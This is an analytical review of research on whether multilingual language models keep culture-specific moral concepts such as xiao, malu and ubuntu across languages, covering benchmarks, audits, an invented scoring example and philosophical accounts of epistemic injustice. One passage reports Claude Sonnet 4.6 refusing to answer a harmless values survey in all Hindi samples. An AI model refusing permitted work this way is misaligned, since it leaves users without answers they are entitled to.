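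Their paper also states that the reasoning language activates "genuinely different moral frameworks", which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Its evidence for this claim is three cases selected for their large shifts. In one, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her because they lost their home to medical debt, not to shower together. A model's reasoning in English was that this was an unnecessary restriction on guests under extreme stress. Its reasoning in Chinese was that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families. The equation covers hundreds of dilemmas, so it is better evidence about the general pattern than three selected cases, although it can't detect a change outside its six categories.

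In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that models gave different verdicts but similar reasons across languages, and they tested more languages. The latest version of their study covers 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of its four benchmarks were originally in English and one in Chinese, and the researchers translated these into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, has judgments collected separately from speakers of each language.

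UniMoral provides the fairest comparison because it scores each answer against the judgments of people who speak the language of the question. The table shows the models' average F1 score, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect.

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

If the models had learned local norms equally well in every language, these scores should have been closer together. But the Hindi results could reflect either English norms or a poor grasp of Hindi, and the table doesn't show which. Some of the models have only about two billion parameters, and small models are especially likely to struggle with languages that are rare in their training text. On the benchmark with Chinese judgments, the models didn't do well in any language. They scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, and nearly as high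 in English, Chinese and Spanish.

Farid and colleagues examined the explanations given by Qwen-3.5-27B, the model with the best average score. They used another language model to rate each explanation against ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, was the most prominent in every language except Hindi. Hindi explanations relied most on deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules. The explanations also went through similar stages, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle.

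Humans checked these ratings on only 40 explanations in English and Hindi. A fixed list of frameworks can also hide what is distinctive in a reason, as a fixed list of moral foundations did with *ren*.

The models' verdicts only partly matched local values. Farid and colleagues tested whether people's moral foundations, measured by questionnaire, predicted the models' decisions on UniMoral. The care foundation did not predict decisions in any language, and no foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Fairness predicted decisions in English and Spanish, but in opposite directions. The test gives little support to the idea that changing the language makes models adopt a community's norms. However, UniMoral is much smaller than the translated benchmarks, so the test may have missed weak relationships.

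### Whether models impose English norms

*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) provides the clearest evidence against the view that models impose English moral norms in other languages. Aksoy gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo a 36-item moral foundations questionnaire in eight languages, 100 times for each model and language. The models rated how well each statement described them. Scores differed by language on all six foundations, and the size and direction of the differences depended on the model. Aksoy concluded that the models do not universally impose English moral norms.

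Comparisons between English and each of the other languages weaken that conclusion, because most of the differences were not statistically significant. Spanish was the main exception, with larger differences in proportionality, loyalty and authority. The models don't give identical answers in every language, but their answers in most languages may be fairly close to their answers in English.

Aksoy also compared the models with people in six of the languages. English answers were the most stable across models and closer to human answers, while Arabic and Japanese answers deviated more. The two GPT models were generally closer to people than the two smaller open models. On loyalty, neither GPT model differed significantly from people overall, but averaging over six languages could hide differences in individual languages.

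A model's answers can vary between languages but vary less than people's judgments do. Suppose people in two countries rate an action's acceptability at 8 and 2 out of 10 on average, and a model rates it 7 and 5 in their respective languages. The model's ratings differ by two points where people's differ by six, and its error is three times as large for the second country as for the first. A test that checks only whether the model's ratings differ would still count this as adaptation.

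Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, compared one multilingual model's moral evaluations with large surveys of public opinion. The model matched opinion best in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. It understated the differences between these countries and the rest of the world, but largely preserved the differences within each group.

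The compression depended on the topic. Judgments on personal and bioethical matters clustered around the Western group's values. The model's condemnation of anti-civic behaviour varied little between countries, but its answers on political violence were more spread out than people's. Vicario and colleagues therefore found evidence that Western norms spread into other languages on some questions, but a general pull towards English would not explain the results for political violence.

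Newer models also change their answers with the language. A 2026 forum post, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each developer. The models scored how important and positive various topics are for society, from 0 to 100, with 20 samples per topic and language. Arabic prompts generally produced lower scores for homosexuality, abortion and premarital sex, and higher scores for religion. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality changed less.

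The Arabic results fit the idea of local norms, though a stereotype of Arabic speakers could produce the same pattern. The Chinese results fit it less well, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, whereas surveys in China have generally found limited acceptance. The two larger models varied more between languages than the smaller ones, which is the reverse of what one would expect if poor language skill caused most of the variation, but the difference between larger and smaller models was not statistically significant. The test covered only four languages, and its writer warns against treating the scores as proof of a coherent set of values for each language.

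### Translation and adaptation

A translated dilemma may describe a different situation. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* used translation prompts that called for natural social-media language, with cultural adaptation where appropriate. A story about someone watching YouTube clips therefore became one about someone using Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform, and a text message became a WeChat link. These changes make the Chinese read naturally but also give the model cues about where the story takes place. The localization experiments showed that a single local word can change a model's answer.

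In the Reddit test, switching both the dilemma and the reasoning from English to Chinese reduced the rate of guilty verdicts by an average of 5.6 points with the original translations and 2.6 points with Google Translate's. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether translation explains about half the effect.

Literal translation has the opposite problem, because a dilemma set at Thanksgiving remains American even if every word is in Korean. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) addressed this with MCLASH, a collection of long dilemmas adapted for speakers of English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. A language model replaced names, companies and customs with local ones, and native speakers corrected the results. For example, a story about Amazon could become one about the Korean company Naver. The collection has 1,852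 situations and 9,260 descriptions of characters.

Models answer from a character's point of view. In one story, an American fire chief let his crew take wood from trees they had cut down. The character judging him values ethical conduct in public service but also thinks people should forgive honest mistakes. When asked whether the character would find it acceptable to punish the chief, the model should answer that the case is ambiguous.

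MCLASH gives the model a description of the values to apply, so it tests whether the model can follow them rather than whether it has learned local opinion. This makes it useful for measuring language skill. Qwen3-4B averaged 64 in English, Chinese and Spanish but 53 in Korean, Hindi and Malay. Different local norms can't easily explain that gap, although adapting the test may have made some versions harder.

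Lee and colleagues also tried to improve the models' reasoning. Their method, MET, has a model choose from 37 moral theories, values and reasoning strategies, then use its choices to reason in the user's language. On Qwen3-4B, this prompting alone left the average MCLASH score almost unchanged, at 58.8. Training the model on its own correct answers to similar dilemmas raised the score to 62.8. The gain from training averaged 3.7 points across three models. Training also made Qwen3-4B reason in the user's language much more often.

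In one example from Lee and colleagues, a model chose "first-principles reasoning" in English and "contractarianism" in Korean for the same situation. They say that the Korean choice reflects Confucian values, but this interpretation relies on a near-equivalent. Contractarianism bases moral rules on what people would agree to, whereas a child in the *Analects* owes reverence to parents without any such agreement. The Korean label may have prompted useful reasoning about relationships, but it omits much of what matters in Confucian ethics.

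### Questionnaires, countries and training

Moral questionnaires have similar limits. Psychologists developed the version that Aksoy used because critics thought its predecessor relied too heavily on Western participants. They tested it in 25 populations, so it is better for comparing countries. But its authority category fits xiao as poorly as the one that researchers looked for in hidden states.

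*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* partly recognised this problem. Its researchers noticed that the Reddit dilemmas mostly involved families, while the Chinese ones mostly involved institutions. They split authority into a family category, which they linked to xiao, and a societal one, which they linked to *zhong*, or loyalty. The split slightly improved their predictions. But they put dilemmas about household rules, siblings or in-laws in the family category, so a high score in that category does not mean that a dilemma involves xiao. The split also keeps xiao under authority, which is close to the translation "obedience".

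Almost all these studies use language as a stand-in for culture, which works as badly for Spanish and Arabic here as it did in the localization tests. Aksoy grouped Spanish and Russian with the Western languages, although many Spanish speakers live outside the countries usually called Western. Opinion also varies within countries. In the data Hämmerl and colleagues collected from people in Germany, the United States and the Czech Republic, individuals and political groups seemed to differ more than the national averages did. A model that matched the Chinese average would still have to represent the views of both sisters in Chengdu.

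Post-training could also make verdicts similar or different across languages. At this stage, developers teach a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and answer in a preferred style. If most of the examples are in English, a model could learn cautious, American-sounding answers whether or not its middle layers use English-like representations. In the forum test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave most topics scores of about 60 to 70 but refused to answer in all 20 samples in Hindi. These refusals look more like a result of uneven safety training than of a moral norm among Hindi speakers.

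Farid and colleagues tried to trace such influences in OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is public, by searching that data for phrases that matched the model's answers. For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from the main stage of training and 2.8% from post-training. The later stages accounted for a larger share of the matches in other languages, especially Russian. Only about 3% of the words in the answers overlapped with matched phrases, so the model was mostly not copying.

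This method can miss the most important influences. Post-training can make a model more lenient without supplying any phrase that the model later repeats. The search also matches exact wording, so phrases in a Chinese answer will mostly lead to Chinese documents even if the model learned the underlying idea from English. For Chinese answers, 89% of the matched web documents were in Chinese, but this does not show that the moral reasoning came from Chinese sources. Comparing the same model's verdicts before and after post-training would be a better test.

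### What a verdict says about a concept

Even with a perfect translation and a model with excellent Chinese, a different verdict in Chinese would not show that the model used a distinct Chinese concept. In the equation for the models' verdicts, suppose the moral foundations in a story add 0.2 to the log odds of "wrong" in both languages. If the model's general severity $\beta_0$ is 0.3 in English and −0.4 in Chinese, the total log odds are 0.5 and −0.2. The probability of "wrong" is then 62% in English and 45% in Chinese, so the verdict changes even though the model gives every consideration the same weight in both languages and uses no distinct Chinese concept.

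An unchanged verdict is just as inconclusive. A model that condemns a son for abandoning his sick mother may be applying xiao, gratitude, care or a general rule against neglect. All four lead to the same verdict, so a model could lose everything distinctive about xiao and still condemn him. Agreement between languages would be equally uninformative about ubuntu if the only question were whether people should help a starving neighbour.

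The reasons a model gives are some evidence of how it reached its verdict, but they are not decisive. A model may reach a verdict on other grounds and then mention Confucius in its reply. In the experiment on reasoning language, about 3% of verdicts changed even among the quarter of cases with the most similar written explanations, compared with 19% overall.

A stronger test would combine the two-by-two design with the paired stories about a reverent and a contemptuous son. In each of the four conditions, researchers would ask whether the son has failed in xiao and measure how much more often the model condemns the contemptuous one. General leniency affects both stories, so it should largely cancel out. If the model distinguishes the sons when it reads Chinese but reasons in English, then reasoning in English does not necessarily erase the distinction. If it distinguishes them only when it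 reasons in Chinese, English reasoning is probably part of the problem. The English stories would need two versions, one that keeps the word xiao and one that says "filial piety". If the model distinguished the sons only in the version with xiao, it would have the concept, but the translation would fail to elicit it.

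## What models say when they answer freely about culture-specific ideas

English speakers usually translate the Indonesian word *malu* as "shame" or "embarrassment". Someone might feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. Anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people. A model that treats *malu* as a purely private feeling will give odd advice, even if its Indonesian is perfect.

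In *AI's Fluency in Other Languages Hides a Western Worldview*, Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years, describes questioning ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian about the word malu. The models mentioned its social side when he asked for a definition, but all three treated it as an individual's emotion when he gave them scenarios that used the word. In one typical answer, the model called it a normal reaction that the person could manage through self-reflection and more confidence.

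The University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, summarises the finding as a failure to recognise the communal side of malu. That summary leaves out the definitions, which show that the models had some of the social meaning available. Barkin published the research as *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI* in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*. His article for general readers doesn't give the number of questions or answers, or mention anyone else judging the answers, so it establishes that the failure happens but not how often.

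### Defining a concept and applying it

When a question names a concept, a model can define it by drawing on encyclopedia articles. To apply the concept unprompted, in a case where a competent speaker would use it although nobody has mentioned it, the model also has to recognize that it is relevant. People show the same gap, as when a manager who can define a conflict of interest fails to notice her own.

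Barkin's scenarios fall between the two abilities because they contained the word *malu*. A harder test would omit the word, describe a young man who contradicts his grandfather at a wedding, and check whether the answer mentions how his family now looks to the other guests. The models might do even worse without the word as a cue. Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar gap in factual knowledge, which models often used only when the prompt named the country.

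Leaving a concept out is sometimes appropriate. Someone who asks in Chinese about the fees at a care home may want only the fees. The standard therefore has to be what speakers of the language would raise in the same situation.

### Choosing the right answer without being able to explain it

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 296 questions about subjects such as kinship, funerals and etiquette among speakers of Igbo, a language of southern Nigeria with about 30 million speakers. The benchmark includes the proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke*, which means that people share resources first across the extended family and then within the nuclear one. The researchers drew the questions from Igbo community sources, and native speakers checked each one. Models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once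 with a short explanation.

Eight models gave explanations for a subset of 59 questions, each asked in English, in Igbo, and in a mixture of the two. One native-speaking linguist scored 1,415 answers. On these questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, choosing the right option 97.2% of the time and giving fully correct explanations 26.0% of the time. No other model gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time.

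Some of the multiple-choice options were probably too easy to reject. One wrong answer about the proverb was that people must divide resources into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A reader who had never heard the proverb might rule that out from its tone. The gap between the formats also weakens the evidence from multiple-choice tests such as BLEnD, including the steering results based on BLEnD.

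If the models understood Igbo culture but lost that understanding when they worked in Igbo, their explanations should have been better in English. But for six of the eight models, the accuracy of the cultural content did not change significantly between English and mixed prompts. The linguist classed 93% of all the English answers as mainly fabricated. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned Igbo culture in any language. An English pivot can't remove content that a model never learned, so too little training text is the simpler explanation.

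Gemini was the exception, as its average cultural accuracy score rose from 0.24 in English to 0.58 with mixed prompts and 0.78 in Igbo, on a scale from 0 to 2. A model that fully converted Igbo questions into English before answering should not have gained from the Igbo wording. Gemini may have connected some of its knowledge to Igbo words, though the linguist could also have marked answers in Igbo more generously.

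The scores depend heavily on one linguist's judgment. The researchers intended to rate accuracy and richness separately, but the two scores were identical for every answer, so they amount to one measurement. The researchers also had Gemini score the other seven models' answers. Its scores for the quality of the Igbo agreed closely with the linguist's, but its scores for cultural accuracy hardly agreed at all and were much higher. This is a reason for caution about Khanuja and colleagues' steering results, which relied on language models to judge cultural faithfulness. Most of the models in the Igbo study are also well behind the best now available, which may explain more of the results.

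### Deciding what an answer left out

The Igbo researchers knew which facts a good explanation had to contain. Audits that look for missing ideas need a similar standard, and it is harder to set when the question doesn't mention a culture. Mollema, who writes on the philosophy of technology, gives the example of asking a model "What gives life to the body?" The answers omit four parts of the person in Akan thought:

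- *okra*, the life force that comes from God and leaves at death;
- *sunsum*, which gives a person's character its force;
- *mogya*, the blood inherited from the mother, which determines the clan;
- *ntoro*, an inheritance from the father that shapes personality.

Akan philosophers disagree about some of these. For example, Gyekye thought the okra was immaterial, while Kwasi Wiredu thought it was partly physical. An answer about the heart and lungs doesn't address that dispute because it leaves out the okra.

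Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, quote the example as Mollema's reflection, not the result of a trial, so it comes with no model, sample or judge. Their definition of erasure helps show what a trial would need, because it requires anyone who claims that an answer erases something to state what knowledge the answer should reflect and describe a better alternative. For instance, omitting someone's nationality from a summary is not erasure if the original document never mentioned it.

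By that standard, the right answer in the Akan example depends on who is asking. A biology student in Kumasi, a mainly Akan city in Ghana, probably wants an answer about oxygen. Someone who asks in Twi, an Akan language, while preparing a funeral speech may well want one about the okra. Researchers could ask a model the same question in both settings, then ask it to define okra. If the definition were accurate but the funeral answer covered only breathing and circulation, the model would have failed to apply a concept it could define.

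A South African study makes a similar claim about ubuntu. For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) collected 112 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026, mostly from the free versions. In 96 of them, the models completed a story about one of twelve people whose names suggest different racial and ethnic groups. One prompt began with the person getting out of bed, and the other with the person collecting a matric certificate (the South African school-leaving qualification) and looking forward to telling the family. The remaining 16 answers were about development, including how African countries can achieve it.

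In the models' stories, characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edges of cities, with little money and relatives who had made sacrifices for them. One ChatGPT character, Mthokozisi Sithole, straightens his sheets as his grandmother taught him and whispers encouragement to himself in Zulu. Another, an Afrikaner named Schalk, has a timetable that runs from that night's celebration to joining an engineering society in February. McKenna and Tshuma argue that the models define African characters through family sacrifice and communal duty but present both in individualist terms, so the stories misrepresent the ubuntu idea of personhood.

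This is a reasonable reading of a story in which relatives make sacrifices so that one person can succeed. In such a story, the community is a means to an individual's success, whereas Metz's version of ubuntu values the relationship itself. But none of the prompts asked about ubuntu, and the matric prompt itself introduced the family. Gender also matters. Grok's Jean, whose name gives no clear sign of race, promises to stay at the same table annoying her relatives. McKenna and Tshuma interpreted all the stories themselves, and they call the results suggestive rather than definitive.

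It is also unclear what kind of story would have counted as evidence against their claim. If a Black character felt no duty to others, they could say the model had left ubuntu out, and if the character did, they could say it had misunderstood ubuntu. A fairer test would set the standard beforehand. Models could finish a story about a family that has more milk than it needs and a neighbour who has none. South African readers, without knowing which model wrote each ending, could then judge whether the family shares out of kindness or because it owes the neighbour the milk.

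The development answers are easier to check because each one either mentions a body of thought or doesn't. None of the 16 mentioned ubuntu economics or Samir Amin, an Egyptian economist who criticised mainstream ideas of development. One mentioned Dambisa Moyo's *Dead Aid*. McKenna and Tshuma acknowledge that models can write about African thinkers when asked, so this is another case of knowledge that appears only when the question names it. Counting the Western economists named in the same answers would show whether the models left out theorists in general or just African ones.

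### Answers that vary less than people's

If models used the same few ideas in every language, their free answers should be more alike across languages than people's are. Wu and Piper (2026) tested this in *Lessons Without Borders?* with the morals that readers draw from stories. They translated summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, into 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, for a total of 588 morals. Seven models did the same task while simulating a native speaker from the relevant country.

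Nearly all the models wrote story morals that varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. Two small models' morals varied more than people's but matched them poorly, so the variation probably reflects low quality. Writing the prompts in the readers' own languages made Gemini's morals more varied and GPT-4o's less varied, but both still varied less than people's.

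This uniformity may have little to do with culture. Each human moral came from a different person, while one model wrote all 14 of its versions. On the researchers' similarity scale, morals by people writing in different languages averaged 0.42. Morals by people writing in the same language averaged only 0.011 higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the human variety therefore comes from differences between individuals. Asking the model several times in one language, and comparing those answers with its answers in other languages, would show whether it also lacks cultural variety.

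Wu and Piper also collected more than 2,100 judgments on morals for five of the stories, from readers in all 14 language groups. Among morals written by people, readers slightly preferred those from their own culture. But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human-written ones from any culture. Readers can like a smooth, widely acceptable answer even if it leaves out something distinctive, so user satisfaction is a poor test of whether a model has preserved a concept.

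The models also favoured common values such as security and benevolence. When GPT-4o sorted the morals into ten standard values, 35.9% of the human ones fitted none of them, compared with 2.6% of the models'. When Gemini sorted them, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The size of the gap depends on which model does the sorting, but in both cases more of the human morals fell outside the list. One German reader's moral for a Korean novel, "Fate takes strange paths", is hard to place under any value on such a list.

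Naming a culture can make answers less varied. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked one model, Gemini 3 Flash, for English metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom. The prompts named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no country, and the model gave 20 answers for each pairing of topic and prompt type, 600 in total. Although the model was asked to avoid clichés, 17 of the 20 metaphors for death in India described a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky, an image from the Advaita Vedanta school of Hindu philosophy. For death in China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

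The researchers then measured whether the metaphors written without a named country were closer to the American ones than to those of each of the other four countries. These default metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones in six of the 20 comparisons and to the other country's in two. The other 12 showed no significant difference, including all four for family, the concept nearest to xiao. Because the model answered only in English, the study can't show whether an American default would persist in Chinese. No people judged the metaphors, and the program used to measure similarity may score two images as alike when an Indian reader would find them quite different.

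### Explanations that don't involve an English pivot

Barkin suggests that English acts as a hidden intermediary, and cites an Oxford study, apparently the one by Schut and colleagues. But his experiments, like the other audits, examined only models' answers, and answers can't show which representations a model used to produce them.

Post-training could produce the same advice about malu. A model post-trained to answer personal questions by suggesting self-reflection and firmer boundaries could give that advice in Indonesian even if its middle layers represented malu perfectly. Comparing an open model's responses to Barkin's scenarios before and after post-training would show whether this had happened.

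Barkin mentions that Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen tend to advise silence or indirect phrasing in a workplace disagreement, while Western models recommend speaking directly in private. But Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen 3 was also trained mostly on English text. If both claims are right, a model trained mostly on English doesn't have to give American advice, because the Chinese text in its training data or the developers' choices in post-training can outweigh the English.

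A shortage of training text is a weaker explanation for the malu results than for the Igbo results, because the models could define malu. It could still contribute, since a model may have been trained on several good explanations of the word but few conversations in which Indonesians use it to advise one another. Those conversations are more useful for learning when the concept applies.

### Scoring an answer about a parent's care

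Researchers have written filial dilemmas for models, but searches found no comparable audit of amae. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of individualism and collectivism in models' advice, includes a dilemma very close to the case of the daughter abroad. An eldest child has a career opportunity in another country, but the parents are ageing and the younger siblings can't manage alone. The prompt also states that relatives and the community call it the eldest child's duty to stay, so it tests how a model weighs a duty the user has described and can't show whether the model would have thought of that duty itself.

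*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses a better format for that purpose. Its prompt asks models to list every morally relevant feature of a story and doesn't name a concept. In its example, Anika Patel wants to replace a family ritual for sharing out the care of elderly relatives with a paid agency. This story also gives the model part of the answer, because her father explains that the tradition teaches younger members their duties. To test xiao, the story should give the facts without such explanations.

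In an invented case of that kind, Lin works in Shenzhen, and her 79-year-old father can no longer live alone in Chengdu. She offers to pay for a good care home, but admits that she loses her temper on the phone and has called him a burden. He would rather stay at home with a live-in carer, and has told Lin he plans to withhold the carer's last month of wages. He has looked after Lin's mother's grave since she died two years ago. Lin asks in Chinese what she should do, without using the word 孝.

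Three of the four inferences listed earlier for xiao apply to her question. An answer gets 2 points for drawing an inference, 1 for giving the right advice for a reason that has nothing to do with xiao, and 0 for missing or contradicting it. Consider three possible answers, also invented:

- **Answer A** recommends the care home as the safest choice and suggests shorter phone calls if they upset Lin. It tells her to warn her father that withholding wages is illegal, and to visit the grave if that would help her grieve.
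- **Answer B** accepts either arrangement, but tells Lin that paying for a father while calling him a burden is not looking after him. She should gently urge him to pay the carer, because letting him cheat someone would fail him too. She should also arrange for someone to tend the grave, since she still owes her mother that.
- **Answer C** explains that filial piety is central to Chinese culture. Lin should move home, follow her father's wishes, leave the wages to him and keep up the rites that she owes her mother.

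| Inference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support given with contempt is a failure | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A child should object when a parent is about to do wrong | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Duties continue after a parent dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **2** | **6** | **2** |

Answer C is the only one that mentions filial piety, but it scores the same as answer A because it mostly treats xiao as obedience. A count of Confucian terms would have ranked C first. The two answers fail on different inferences, which the equal totals don't show, so researchers should report each inference separately. The remaining inference, about concealing a parent's theft, doesn't apply here, since Lin's father hasn't withheld anything yet. It would apply if he had already cheated the carer and Lin were wondering whether to report him.

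In a separate conversation, the researcher would ask the same model to define 孝, and would score the definition on the same three inferences. A model that scored 6 on the definition and 2 on Lin's case would have much of the concept but not apply it unprompted. A score of 2 on both would suggest that the model lacked the content, but wouldn't show whether the model had lost that content or never learned it. Either conclusion would require many cases and several answers to each.

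At least two Chinese-speaking raters should score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Other Chinese speakers should answer Lin's question first, because the scoring assumes that Chinese speakers would raise these points themselves. If few of them mention the grave, a model that leaves it out has not missed anything Lin would expect to hear.

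## When replacing a concept wrongs the people who use it

A Chinese speaker who asks about xiao and gets advice about obedience has received a poor answer, but she has not necessarily been wronged. People often put up with clumsy translations and ignorant advisers, and they seldom call it injustice. Philosophers who think such an answer can also wrong her usually start from Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which is about the wrongs people suffer as knowers.

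### Fricker's account

Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who worked in a physics department at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor there kept molesting her, and she resigned after the stress made her ill. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could only say that her reasons for leaving were personal, and officials rejected the claim. In 1975, a group of women she had turned to for help coined the term "sexual harassment" for what had happened to her and many of them.

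Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. It occurs only when a person has a strong interest in making an experience understood but lacks the concept for it because of hermeneutical marginalisation, meaning that the person's group has had an unfairly small part in forming the concepts a society shares. Someone with a disease that no doctor has yet described can't explain what is happening to him either, but Fricker puts that down to bad luck. Hermeneutical injustice doesn't require anyone in particular to be at fault. The professor also lacked the concept, though he benefited from its absence.

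### When the speakers already have the concept

Zulu speakers have the concept of ubuntu, and a Chinese daughter can discuss xiao with her sister. Fricker's original account fits this case badly because, if a concept is missing, only the model lacks it.

It may not fit Wood's case very well either. The philosopher Rebecca Mason pointed out in 2011 that Wood sought out a feminist group, which suggests that she already understood that someone had wronged her. She lacked a description that officials would accept. In later work Fricker allowed for cases like this, in which a group understands its own experience but can't make outsiders understand it.

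Two papers from 2012 address such cases directly. Gaile Pohlhaus argued that marginalised people often develop good concepts for their own lives, and that people with more power can decline to learn them. She called this wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Kristie Dotson objected that Fricker wrote as if a society had a single stock of concepts, when different communities have different ones. In what she called contributory injustice, a speaker has the concepts she needs, but her listeners keep using their own prejudiced ones, so she can't add what she knows to common knowledge. For example, a magistrate who could learn what a witness means by ubuntu might keep treating her appeal to it as a plea for leniency.

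The wilful part must lie with people, because a language model doesn't refuse to learn anything. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) attributes it to the people who build and oversee the systems. Their power makes them less likely to notice such failures, or to fix them after seeing the evidence.

If that is right, it matters what a developer knows. A developer that has never heard of malu has a gap in its product, but one that has read Barkin's findings, could easily improve the model's advice and doesn't bother is much closer to what Pohlhaus described. It matters how easy the improvement is because some improvements conflict with others. Han and colleagues found that training which helps a model carry facts between languages also weakens its local knowledge. A developer that accepts this loss so that Korean users get better answers about science hasn't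 obviously refused to listen to anyone.

Fricker's condition about marginalisation also fits some speakers better than others. Zulu speakers have had little influence over the main models, while Chinese speakers have their own publishers, universities and AI companies, and can ask a model built in Hangzhou about xiao. Chinese speakers may have had little say in how an American model answers the same question, but it would be an exaggeration to say they are shut out of forming the concepts they live by. The condition better fits a Chinese-speaking family in Ohio trying to explain itself to an English-speaking social worker.

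### Three arguments about language technology

Critics of language technology say a tool has language modelling bias if its design makes it less accurate in some languages, so that their speakers have to simplify what they say to suit it. Hungarian, for example, has everyday words for an elder and a younger brother but only a rare one for a brother of either age. A leading translation program turned "My brother is three years younger than me" into a Hungarian sentence about an elder brother who is three years younger. In another case, engineers had designed a program to translate from French to Italian through English, and it turned a female cousin into a male one because the English word "cousin" doesn't mark sex.

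The critics argue that the bias is wrong because it continues an older inequality. Developers want methods that work for hundreds of languages at once, so they pass over whatever would require a speaker's knowledge. The communities that lose out include many that colonial powers had already expected to adapt. Once the gaps become normal, some people can say exactly what they mean and others can't, which the critics count as hermeneutical injustice. They object to one culture dominating others, not to cultures borrowing from each other.

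Their definition deliberately excludes shortages of training text, so it is awkward to apply to ubuntu, where the main problem may be too little Zulu text. It fits much better with the middle-layer alignment that Han and colleagues tested, which trains a model to represent a sentence and its translation more alike, even when the translation leaves something out.

Kay and colleagues are more concerned with what they call generative hermeneutical ignorance, in which a model leaves out or misrepresents a marginalised group because it lacks the cultural background. In their example, pictures from the image generator Midjourney show a time traveller taking selfies with people from the past. Native Americans and Japanese warriors all smile broadly at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside Aztec warriors. Smiles don't mean the same thing everywhere, and the pictures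 give no sign of the violence between the conquistadors and the Aztecs.

They also describe a second wrong, hermeneutical access injustice, in which people get worse information because of who they are or which language they use. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 about casualties in particular airstrikes. For an attack on alleged Kurdish fighters, it gave lower figures on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli airstrikes, it gave higher figures in Arabic than in Hebrew.

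Training a model to give the same answers in every language could fix the first of these wrongs and make the second worse. The casualty figures are a problem because they differ between languages, while an account of xiao may be a problem because it is the same as an English account of obedience.

Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, describes a slower process called generative hermeneutical erasure. Mollema draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared our certainties to hinges because they must stay fixed for us to question other things. The sisters in Chengdu can argue about the care home because neither doubts that xiao matters. Mollema argues that models present Western ways of understanding things as neutral. As people in other cultures rely more on the models, their own concepts stop serving as hinges, and eventually they may lose those concepts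 altogether.

Mollema tried the questions from the Akan example on ChatGPT in July 2025 but does not provide transcripts or the number of attempts, so the test is more an illustration than a measurement.

Mollema argues that the overlap between cultures does not rule out erasure, because erasure affects what is rare in the training text. What cultures share, such as knowing to take an umbrella when it looks like rain, is safe because it is common there. In the case of xiao, a model might lose the duty to object reverently to a father's wrongdoing but would keep the duty not to abandon a sick mother.

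### What a charge of erasure has to establish

Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure has six parts. The main three are the target (what has gone missing) and the two mentioned earlier, base knowledge (what the output should reflect) and a better alternative. The other three are where to look for the omission, how the output plays down the target, and which social or historical pattern makes this objectionable.

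One of their examples is a summary of a news article that says a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The target is the role of the police, and the base knowledge comes from the article itself. A better summary would say that police officers shot and killed him. The pattern is the habit of playing down police violence, which critics of the news media have documented.

The table applies the three main requirements to the arguments above.

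| | Target | Base knowledge | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling bias | A distinction that English doesn't mark | The original sentence | A translation that keeps the distinction or asks about it |
| Hermeneutical ignorance | A group's experience as its members understand it | The group's history and customs | A portrayal that members would recognise |
| Access injustice | Facts that speakers of one language don't get | The best evidence about the event | The same facts in every language |
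| Hermeneutical erasure | A community's way of making sense of things | The ways of making sense that people actually use | Unclear |

Translation is the easiest case because the original sentence determines what the output should contain, while erasure is the hardest. Mollema doesn't want models to give Akan answers by default but doesn't say what they should do instead. Liu and colleagues accept that this is difficult but still ask for an attempt. Specifying who is asking and why, as with the funeral speech in Twi, would make the alternative easier to state.

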